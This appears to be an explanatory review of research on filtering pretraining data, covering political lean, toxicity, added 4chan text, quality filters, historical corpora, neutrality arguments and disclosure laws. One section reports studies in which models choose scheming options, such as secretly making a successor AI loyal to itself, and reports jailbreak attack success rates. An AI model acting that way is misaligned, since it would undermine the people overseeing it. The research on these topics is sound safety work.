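The experiment shows that civil partisan text can change a model's answers. It added this text to models that were already trained, so it can't show how a model would turn out if its developers had removed political argument before pretraining.

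### The political lean of open corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured how much partisan text developers use in training. They used language models to classify large samples of English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
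| Dolma 3 (pretraining, Olmo 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining, Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (pretraining, Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example conversations (later training, Olmo 3) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preferred and rejected answers (later training, Olmo 3) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The share of political text was 1.7 to 2.7 times as high in the pretraining corpora as in the later training data, but the later data were more one-sided. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

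The researchers also compared the stances of data and models on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare, and law and order. For the data, they calculated

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O is the number that oppose it. For the models, they used 239 statements from European voting advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, varying the wording. The average correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data was 0.88. It was already 0.92 for Olmo 3's base model, the version that exists before later training. For Pythia it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

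These correlations don't show what would happen if a developer removed political text. The pretraining corpora were so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model's stances would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The match therefore can't show that a model got its stances from particular documents. Ceron and colleagues call the link "associative rather than causal".

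The stance formula also doesn't account for the number of documents. If 300 documents support a policy and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. A filter that deletes nine tenths of each side leaves 30 and 10, and the stance is still 0.5. A model trained on the remaining 40 documents might have the same lean, a weaker one or none. It might also learn a lean from text that the classifier counted as neutral, such as novels or advice columns.

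The similarity between the corpora suggests that ordinary filtering has little effect on which way they lean, although how strongly they leaned differed on some issues. This fits the earlier finding that quality classifiers don't screen out political content.

### Producing toxic text and recognising it

The experimental evidence on toxicity is better. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. In some experiments, they started from a version of C4 made without the word blocklist and deleted documents that Perspective scored above a cut-off for toxicity.

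Stricter filtering made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it, even after further training on labelled examples. On every recognition test, the best model was trained on data filtered the opposite way, with the least toxic documents removed. A company that builds a moderation tool might therefore want text that the developer of a children's tutor would remove.

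Toxicity filtering also affected answers to ordinary questions. Deleting the most toxic 24 percent of the data lowered average performance on question-answering tests by 2.0 percent, and deleting 39 percent lowered it by 2.7 percent. Deleting the least toxic 8 percent raised it by 1.7 percent, so the declines can't be due only to having less data. Because training is expensive, the researchers trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be chance.

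Reducing a model's toxic output can conflict with improving its performance. In the Pile, books had the highest toxicity scores of any source but also scored high for quality, since a well-edited novel can contain swearing and sex. Removing books lowered the models' toxic output by 6.2 percent, but it also lowered question-answering performance by 2.7 percent and recognition of toxicity by 1.3 percent. Filtering C4 for quality improved most question answering but increased toxic output.

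Longpre and colleagues advise developers to give priority during pretraining to the model's ability to recognize toxic text, because they can reduce its toxic output later. Welbl and colleagues' experiment supports this advice, since checking the model's output reduced toxicity more than their strictest training data filter did.

### Adding text from 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic training text makes later correction easier. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 text, about 20 billion tokens, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, raising its share from 0 to 25 percent.

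They then applied several treatments, including steering. Steering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that distinguish toxic from harmless text, then shifts the activity away from toxicity as the model writes. The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of one set of prompts.

| Treatment | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
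| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the other model without treatment, but less toxic with any of the treatments. Strong steering raised its error in predicting general text from 2.62 to 3.23, while weak steering raised it only to 2.65. Steering became less effective when 4chan text made up more than 10 percent of the training data.

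The researchers explain this by how clearly a model represents toxicity. A model has to represent more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the concept's direction, with length 1, and the maximum is over every other concept j. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Suppose toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with medical descriptions of the body. Moving the model's activity one unit away from toxicity then also moves it 0.8 units along the medical direction, which could spoil an answer about an injury. With an overlap of 0.3, the side effect is much smaller.

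In a toy model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, rare patterns became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. In larger models, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from different parts of each model's internal activity. The classifiers were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate on average in a model trained with 25 percent 4chan text, and more of them were highly accurate. The researchers did not measure entanglement directly in the larger models, so this result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

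Li and colleagues also attacked the models with text designed to force harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack worked on 38.5 percent of prompts for the model trained on 10 percent 4chan text and 46 percent for the model trained only on C4. They used 200 prompts, so this gap could be due to chance.

The benefit might be smaller for a developer who only stopped filtering the web, because this would not add a large share of text from one abusive forum. Anyone who published the base model without treating it to reduce toxicity would also be releasing a more toxic model.

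### Unfiltered text and more computing power

Quality filters usually remove far more text than toxicity filters do. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether large models need quality filters. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of random Common Crawl samples.

Researchers compared five filters on a sample of 670 million tokens, of which the filters kept between 2.1 and 50.4 percent. The smallest model did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. The researchers measured how well each model predicted three collections of cleaned or artificially written text, so the advantage of unfiltered training did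 not come from predicting junk better.

Part of the reason is that filtered text runs out. The strictest filter left about 14 million tokens, so the models had to train on the same text repeatedly. Large models can also learn from poor text. Adding pages whose words had been shuffled eventually improved a model with 330 million parameters, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

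The result has little practical effect on developers today. Larger samples needed more passes through the data before the unfiltered version outperformed the filtered one. The researchers estimate that a developer using a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens would need about 10³⁰ calculations to reach that point, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They extrapolated this from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times as large. They expect filtering to remain important when computing power is limited.

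Mohri and colleagues also expect enough false text to do harm. To estimate how much there is, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions. For questions about world religions, an average of 5.9 pages supported the correct answer and none contradicted it. For astronomy, the averages were 2.0 and 0.14. This is reassuring about settled facts, but it can't be extended to questions such as whether abortion should be legal, which have no agreed answer to check pages against. They did not measure toxicity or political views, and they did not train their models further.

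### Old books and newspapers

Some developers can't delete much text without running short. Common Corpus is a collection of public-domain writing in several languages, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Much of this writing expresses views about race, women and religion that were common then but that many readers now find offensive.

For *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) first tried a modern toxicity classifier on this material. It gave higher scores to text with many capital letters or with words such as "fear" and "army". A word list would also have made mistakes, because in one collection of old newspapers "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal.

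They built their own classifier, which scores a passage from 0 to 3 on each of five kinds of harm: bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability, plus violence. They leave passages with low total scores alone, add a content warning to those that total 4 to 6 or score 3 on any single kind of harm, and have a language model rewrite those that total 7 or more.

Suppose an 1860s newspaper column scores 3 for contempt towards Irish immigrants and 2 for contempt towards Catholics. It keeps its original words but gets a warning explaining why they may be harmful. If it also scores 2 for a threat of violence, the total is 7 and the model rewrites it, keeping the style and tone where possible. If a passage contains only hostility, the model may turn it into an argument against hostility.

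For historical text, a warning seems better than a rewrite. A model trained on the rewritten column could describe the newspaper as friendly to Irish immigrants, which would mislead anyone who asked about attitudes at the time. The scores depend heavily on Llama 3.1, which labelled the classifier's training examples. People labelled only 15 passages to guide it. Arnett and colleagues tested the classifier but did not report training a language model on the treated text, so the effect of the warnings and rewrites on a model is unknown.

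### Safer behaviour that lasts

In other experiments, changing the pretraining data made models safer, and the effect survived later training. Maini and colleagues found that models of 1.7 billion parameters complied with fewer harmful requests when the pretraining data included rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. After ordinary safety training, all their models refused nearly every harmful request, but the differences returned when the researchers trained them a little further on mathematics problems. A further measure lowered compliance from 20 percent to 8.4 percent.

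That measure was a warning marker, which the researchers inserted at random points in harmful training text. As the model writes, a program drops the half of its possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. The marker worked far less well when the researchers introduced it only after pretraining, with compliance at about 30 percent. Deleting harmful text had made the model less safe, and the lasting benefit came from rewriting, explaining and marking it.

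These additions don't have to make a model less capable. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes starting them at different points in a run of 600 billion tokens. Starting earlier caused no obvious loss of ability and seemed to improve it.

Filtering alone worked better in *Alignment Pretraining*, which concerned text about AI systems. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on invented dilemmas, such as whether an AI should secretly make its successor loyal to itself. A model trained on ordinary data chose the bad option 45 percent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI, which meant dropping about 9 percent of the documents, lowered the rate to 31 percent. Keeping that discussion and adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 percent.

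The artificial documents described situations similar to those in the test, which made the test easier. But on separate questions without matching documents, the rate of bad choices fell from 40 percent to 22 percent with filtering and to 6 percent with the added documents. The advantage of the added documents lasted through identical later training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model then chose badly 34 percent of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9 percent of the time. Average performance on general tests fell by at most 4 percentage points.

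In a result similar to that of the 4chan experiment, a model trained with extra documents about misbehaving AI chose badly more often than the ordinary model at first, but less often after later training. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to correct.

Filtering has its most durable effect on factual knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that could help someone build a weapon. Their strictest filter deleted the 8.4 percent of pretraining documents that contained at least two listed terms. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, but the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

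O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering has a lasting effect on specific knowledge, but not on toxicity or the tendency to comply with harmful requests. This is consistent with Wu's argument that a model can write a racist essay without having been trained on one.

### Would larger models behave the same way?

The models that these researchers trained from scratch had at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The results on knowledge are the most likely to carry over to those larger models, because Rathi and Radford found that removing medical text set larger models back more. Mohri and colleagues likewise found that larger models gained more from unfiltered text, although their estimate for the whole web is speculative.

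The 4chan result is harder to extend to larger models. If a small model represents toxicity poorly because it has too few dimensions, a larger model might represent it clearly after reading much less abuse, and adding more would then bring little benefit. The similar result in *Alignment Pretraining* is some evidence that the effect isn't limited to models with 1 billion parameters, but it involved a different kind of text.

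Later training at large companies is also more extensive than in most of these experiments, and it might erase differences that survived here. Companies still filter, and the *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, says that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms.

There is hardly any earlier work on politics to build on. Before deleting political argument from training data, a developer would need to compare two models trained from scratch, one with it and one without. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Ceron and colleagues trained such a pair.

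## Whether a filter can be neutral

If a developer did train two such models, one with political argument and one without, the comparison would show only what the filter changed. People would still disagree about whether the filter was fair. Fisher and colleagues hold that AI can't be completely neutral in politics, and a similar argument about filters has four steps:

1. A developer has to leave some text out.
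2. To choose which text to leave out, the developer needs a standard.
3. Any standard treats some mistakes as worse than others, or some kinds of text as more valuable than others.
4. Ranking mistakes and texts in this way is a value judgement.

If all four steps hold, every filter depends on somebody's values, and a person with different values could have built a different one.

### Training on everything, or on a random sample

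Even a developer who trained on every available page without filtering would be using material that people had already shaped. *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) describes two biases that exist before any filter runs. One comes from history, since a country that has never had a woman president has no photographs of one. The other comes from what people record, keep and put online. For example, Gestapo officers burned their files at the end of the Second World War to avoid prosecution.

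A developer could also delete pages at random, which requires no opinion about any page. Removing nine pages in ten would take about 90 percent of every large group's text, so the rule would be neutral in effect. But the remaining pages would have the same proportions of spam, abuse and partisan argument as the original web, and a developer who accepts those proportions is using the web as a standard. Fisher and colleagues similarly say that political inaction favours whichever side is already stronger.

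### How bad is a mistake?

The third step resembles an old argument about science. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, not only when they choose a subject to study. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

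The same reasoning applies to a filter's cut-off. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability p that a page is abusive. Let K be the harm of keeping an abusive page and D the harm of deleting a harmless one. Deleting the page does less harm on average when

p > D / (D + K)

A developer who thinks keeping an abusive page is nine times as bad as deleting a harmless one should delete every page that has more than a 0.1 probability of being abusive. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5, and if deleting a harmless page is four times as bad, it is 0.8. The developer has to decide how bad each mistake is, because the classifier only estimates the probability that a page is abusive. OpenAI implicitly made this decision for DALL·E 2 when it chose to catch nearly all the bad images even though this meant removing many harmless ones.

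Some philosophers object that a scientist only needs to report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave others to decide whether to act on it. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which again requires deciding how much evidence is enough. Philosophers still dispute this reply, but a filter's developer can't use the objection, because the developer acts by deleting pages.

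A developer can, however, leave part of the decision to the people who use the data, as the OSCAR team did by labelling adult pages instead of deleting them. The team still chose which pages to label and whose list of adult sites to use.

### Values everyone shares

The fourth step is true. The argument therefore shows that every filter contains value judgements, but not that every filter takes a side in a dispute or that all filters are equally partial. Deleting the hundredth copy of a cookie notice, for example, reflects the judgement that a model should learn from varied text, and hardly anyone disagrees with that.

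Rudner concluded that scientists become more objective by being precise about the value judgements they make. Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, reached a similar position from feminist theory. Haraway criticises the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere, and argues that all knowledge comes from people in particular positions. A classifier that labels text as "quality" because it resembles Wikipedia and Reddit-linked pages is open to this criticism. But Haraway also rejects the view that all accounts are just moves in a struggle for power, and insists on faithful accounts of a real world. On this view, a developer should say whose standard a filter applies and take responsibility for what it misses.

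Neutrality can also come in degrees, an idea Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger likewise thinks perfect neutrality across all cultures and periods is probably impossible in practice, but he defends a "good enough" neutrality. For example, when OpenAI reweighted the filtered images for DALL·E 2, it kept the same definition of an unacceptable image, but the filter's effect on men and women became much less lopsided.

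### Bias and base rates

A group can also lose a larger share of its text because more of that text is abusive or spam. Suppose 10 percent of the pages on a football forum are abusive, compared with 5 percent on a chess forum. A filter that deletes every abusive page and nothing else will remove twice as large a share of the football forum.

The filter could remove the same share of pages from both forums only by making mistakes. To remove 5 percent from each, it would have to keep 500 abusive football pages. To remove 10 percent from each, it would have to delete 500 harmless chess pages. At any rate between 5 and 10 percent, the two kinds of mistake would add up to 500 pages.

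For an imperfect filter, the removal rate is

removal rate = b × t + (1 − b) × f

where b is the share of pages that are abusive, t is the share of abusive pages the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless pages it deletes by mistake. If t is 80 percent and f is 2 percent in both forums, the filter removes 9.8 percent of the football pages and 5.9 percent of the chess pages. The gap is the difference in abuse, 5 points, multiplied by t − f. A filter that makes mistakes at the same rates in both forums can therefore never produce a gap larger than the real difference in abuse.

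C4's word list removed at least 37 percent of pages in the African American English category and about 6 percent of White-aligned pages. If the gap came only from a difference in the share of pages that deserved deletion, that share would have to be at least 31 points higher in the African American English category, which is a very large difference. This is a rough check, because nobody measured those shares and the African American English category contains many lists of search terms.

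Researchers can get better evidence by having people label a random sample of pages without seeing which ones the filter removed, then comparing how often the filter deletes harmless pages from each group. In a similar comparison, Sap and colleagues (2019) found that among tweets workers had not labelled offensive, a classifier flagged far more of those in African American English than of those in White-aligned English. A difference in how many tweets were offensive can't by itself explain that gap.

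The labels can be biased too. Suppose only 5 percent of the football pages are abusive, but annotators who don't follow football mistake another 500 pages of friendly mockery for abuse. A filter that copies their labels removes 10 percent of the football pages and 5 percent of the chess pages, as in the first example, and appears to make no mistakes when checked against those labels. Labels from football fans might reveal the problem. Researchers can also test pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two dialects, such as "I saw him yesterday" and its equivalent in African American English. This test doesn't require an estimate of how much abuse each group writes, but it covers only the wording researchers think to include.

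Even with perfect labels, there is more than one way to treat groups equally. The imperfect filter above makes mistakes at the same rates in both forums, but 18 percent of the football pages it deletes are harmless, compared with 32 percent of the chess pages it deletes. Any filter that deletes some harmless pages and has the same error rates in both forums will produce such a difference if one forum has more abuse than the other. A developer has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

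Base rates are harder to establish in politics, where people also dispute the labels. Fisher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the quality of information differs between political viewpoints, and warn that a developer who pursues neutrality may have to include more misinformation. If so, a filter for false claims might remove more from one side without being biased, but that side may not trust whoever decides what is false.

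### Approval from both sides

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a way to measure neutrality without first agreeing on which view is correct. Under its standard, "maximum equal approval", as many people as possible on each side of a dispute should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on both sides. Stray rejects the simpler goal that AI should never change anyone's mind, because a model trained to meet it might hide good arguments or even lie to keep opinions fixed.

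Stray and colleagues later tested the idea by scoring people's approval of AI answers from 0 to 1. One-sided answers averaged about 0.75 among people on the favoured side and just under 0.5 among their opponents. Answers with a paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals, a fairly small drop from answers that favoured their own side. The drop was larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the other side was simply wrong.

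This test would be harder to apply to a filter. People can read an answer in a minute, but a filter may delete millions of pages on thousands of subjects, and a rule that is balanced on abortion may be lopsided on gun control. A developer could instead survey people about the answers of models trained on the filtered data, but each filter would require a separate training run.

The method can also give odd results when there are few options. Suppose one filter has 62 percent approval on one side and 80 percent on the other, while a second has 64 percent on both. Neither is better for both sides, so the method selects the second, which has no gap between them. That choice lowers one side's approval by 16 points and raises the other's by 2.

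This approach has an advantage over majority voting because it counts each side equally, even if one is much smaller. But somebody still has to define the sides. Stray and colleagues used one survey question for each issue, such as whether abortion should be legal. A leaflet on contraception might divide religious from secular parents, but it might also divide parents from teenagers, and a filter that satisfied both groups of parents might not satisfy teenagers.

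Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values rather than facts. If many people believed a false claim about vaccines, equal approval wouldn't make it true. The researchers expect their method to also encourage accuracy, but they haven't tested this.

### Fisher and colleagues' approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate political neutrality. Most concern a model's answers, but developers could adapt at least four of them to training data.

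| Approximation | How it might apply to a filter | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable pluralism | Keep text from every reasonable viewpoint | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Uniform neutrality | Treat similar pages alike, whichever party they support | Opposing sides often use different vocabularies |
| System transparency | Publish the political lean of the data and of the people who curate it | A biased model can still influence people who know about its bias |
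| Neutrality through diversity | Have many models, trained on differently filtered data | Users need to know how the models differ, and most models lean the same way |

Uniform neutrality is the easiest to test. A researcher could take 1,000 political pages, swap the names of the parties and their leaders, and count how many of the filter's results change. This test would detect a filter that penalises one party's name, but not one that penalises "pro-life" and accepts "pro-choice".

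The last row conflicts with Stray and colleagues' aim. They would rather have an information source that both sides trust than separate sources for hostile groups, although they accept that some AI may openly take a side. Fisher and colleagues see more promise in a market of models with different leanings but acknowledge that contradictory answers may confuse users.

### Sources chosen by communities

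Developers can let people who know a language choose its sources instead of building a better filter. Researchers did this at community events for ROOTS, the training corpus of BLOOM. People who read a language every day are likely to know of good local sites that an English-trained classifier would score low.

Jo and Gebru describe older examples, such as community archives, where the people the records document also own the collection. Mukurtu, a platform for Indigenous communities, lets members label material in their own terms, flag what is sensitive and state who may use it.

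This method hands the choice of standard to other people, who may disagree with one another. Arabic speakers include ministers, exiles, clerics and atheists, and the few who attend an event on language technology may not represent any of these groups well. The method also leaves out people whose favourite sites nobody nominates. Jo and Gebru also report criticism that the quality of a community archive falls as more people contribute.

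### Separate corpora for separate purposes

A developer could also stop looking for one corpus that suits every use. Archives usually begin with a mission statement that says what they collect. The Schlesinger Library at Radcliffe documents women's lives, and few people would call it biased for holding less about men, because it doesn't claim to cover everyone. Jo and Gebru draft a similar statement for a dataset that would complement WebText by collecting language from Americans who seldom write online.

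Different uses can require different filters, since a moderation tool needs toxic examples that a children's tutor doesn't. A mission statement is harder to write for a general-purpose chatbot, which moderators, children and novelists may all use.

Jo and Gebru acknowledge that AI datasets are usually much larger than archives and that careful collection takes more staff, time and money. They also warn that selective collecting gives curators more power, and suggest spreading decisions among several people.

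### What the law makes developers disclose

Rudner's advice to be precise about value judgements could also apply to filters. Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data, but neither requires them to disclose much about filtering.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. The summary must cover 12 items, including whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose. A developer could probably comply by writing that it filtered the data to improve quality and safety. The law doesn't require word lists, cut-offs or removal rates. It sets no penalty of its own, but Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) mentions possible enforcement under the state's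 unfair competition law.

The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary of training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), large companies must list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. They must also describe some of their data processing, particularly how they respected copyright and removed illegal content. Most contested content is legal, so a company whose filter deleted thousands of sex-education pages would apparently not have to disclose it. The Commission lets companies keep their exact curation methods confidential to protect trade secrets. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

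The think tank Open Future argues in *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* that the summaries should describe filtering, because filtering can substantially change what a corpus contains. Its later article, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, reports that major companies were releasing new models without meeting even the EU's weaker standard.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that knowing what a dataset contains doesn't tell outsiders why the developer included that material or how they could challenge the choice. OpenAI's disclosure under the California law, for example, names broad categories such as public internet sources, licensed datasets and synthetic data. Companies also reveal little about how their crawlers select pages. According to Orr, dataset documentation tends to present improvised decisions as an orderly plan, so readers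 can't see that the developers could have decided otherwise.

Companies have reasons to disclose little. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits discourage openness, and that xAI challenged the California law in court, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

Jo and Gebru use archives as a model for fuller disclosure, recommending that developers record what they add to a dataset, what they remove and how they reached each decision. If developers published a filter's rules, its cut-off and a random sample of the deleted pages, outsiders could estimate removal rates and look for the kinds of error described above. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's word list because they could compare the corpus with and without it.

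However, spammers could use a published list to avoid the filter, and a published sample of deleted pages might expose private details that the developer had good reason to remove. A developer could reduce these risks by publishing the removal rates and letting outside researchers inspect the deleted pages under supervision.
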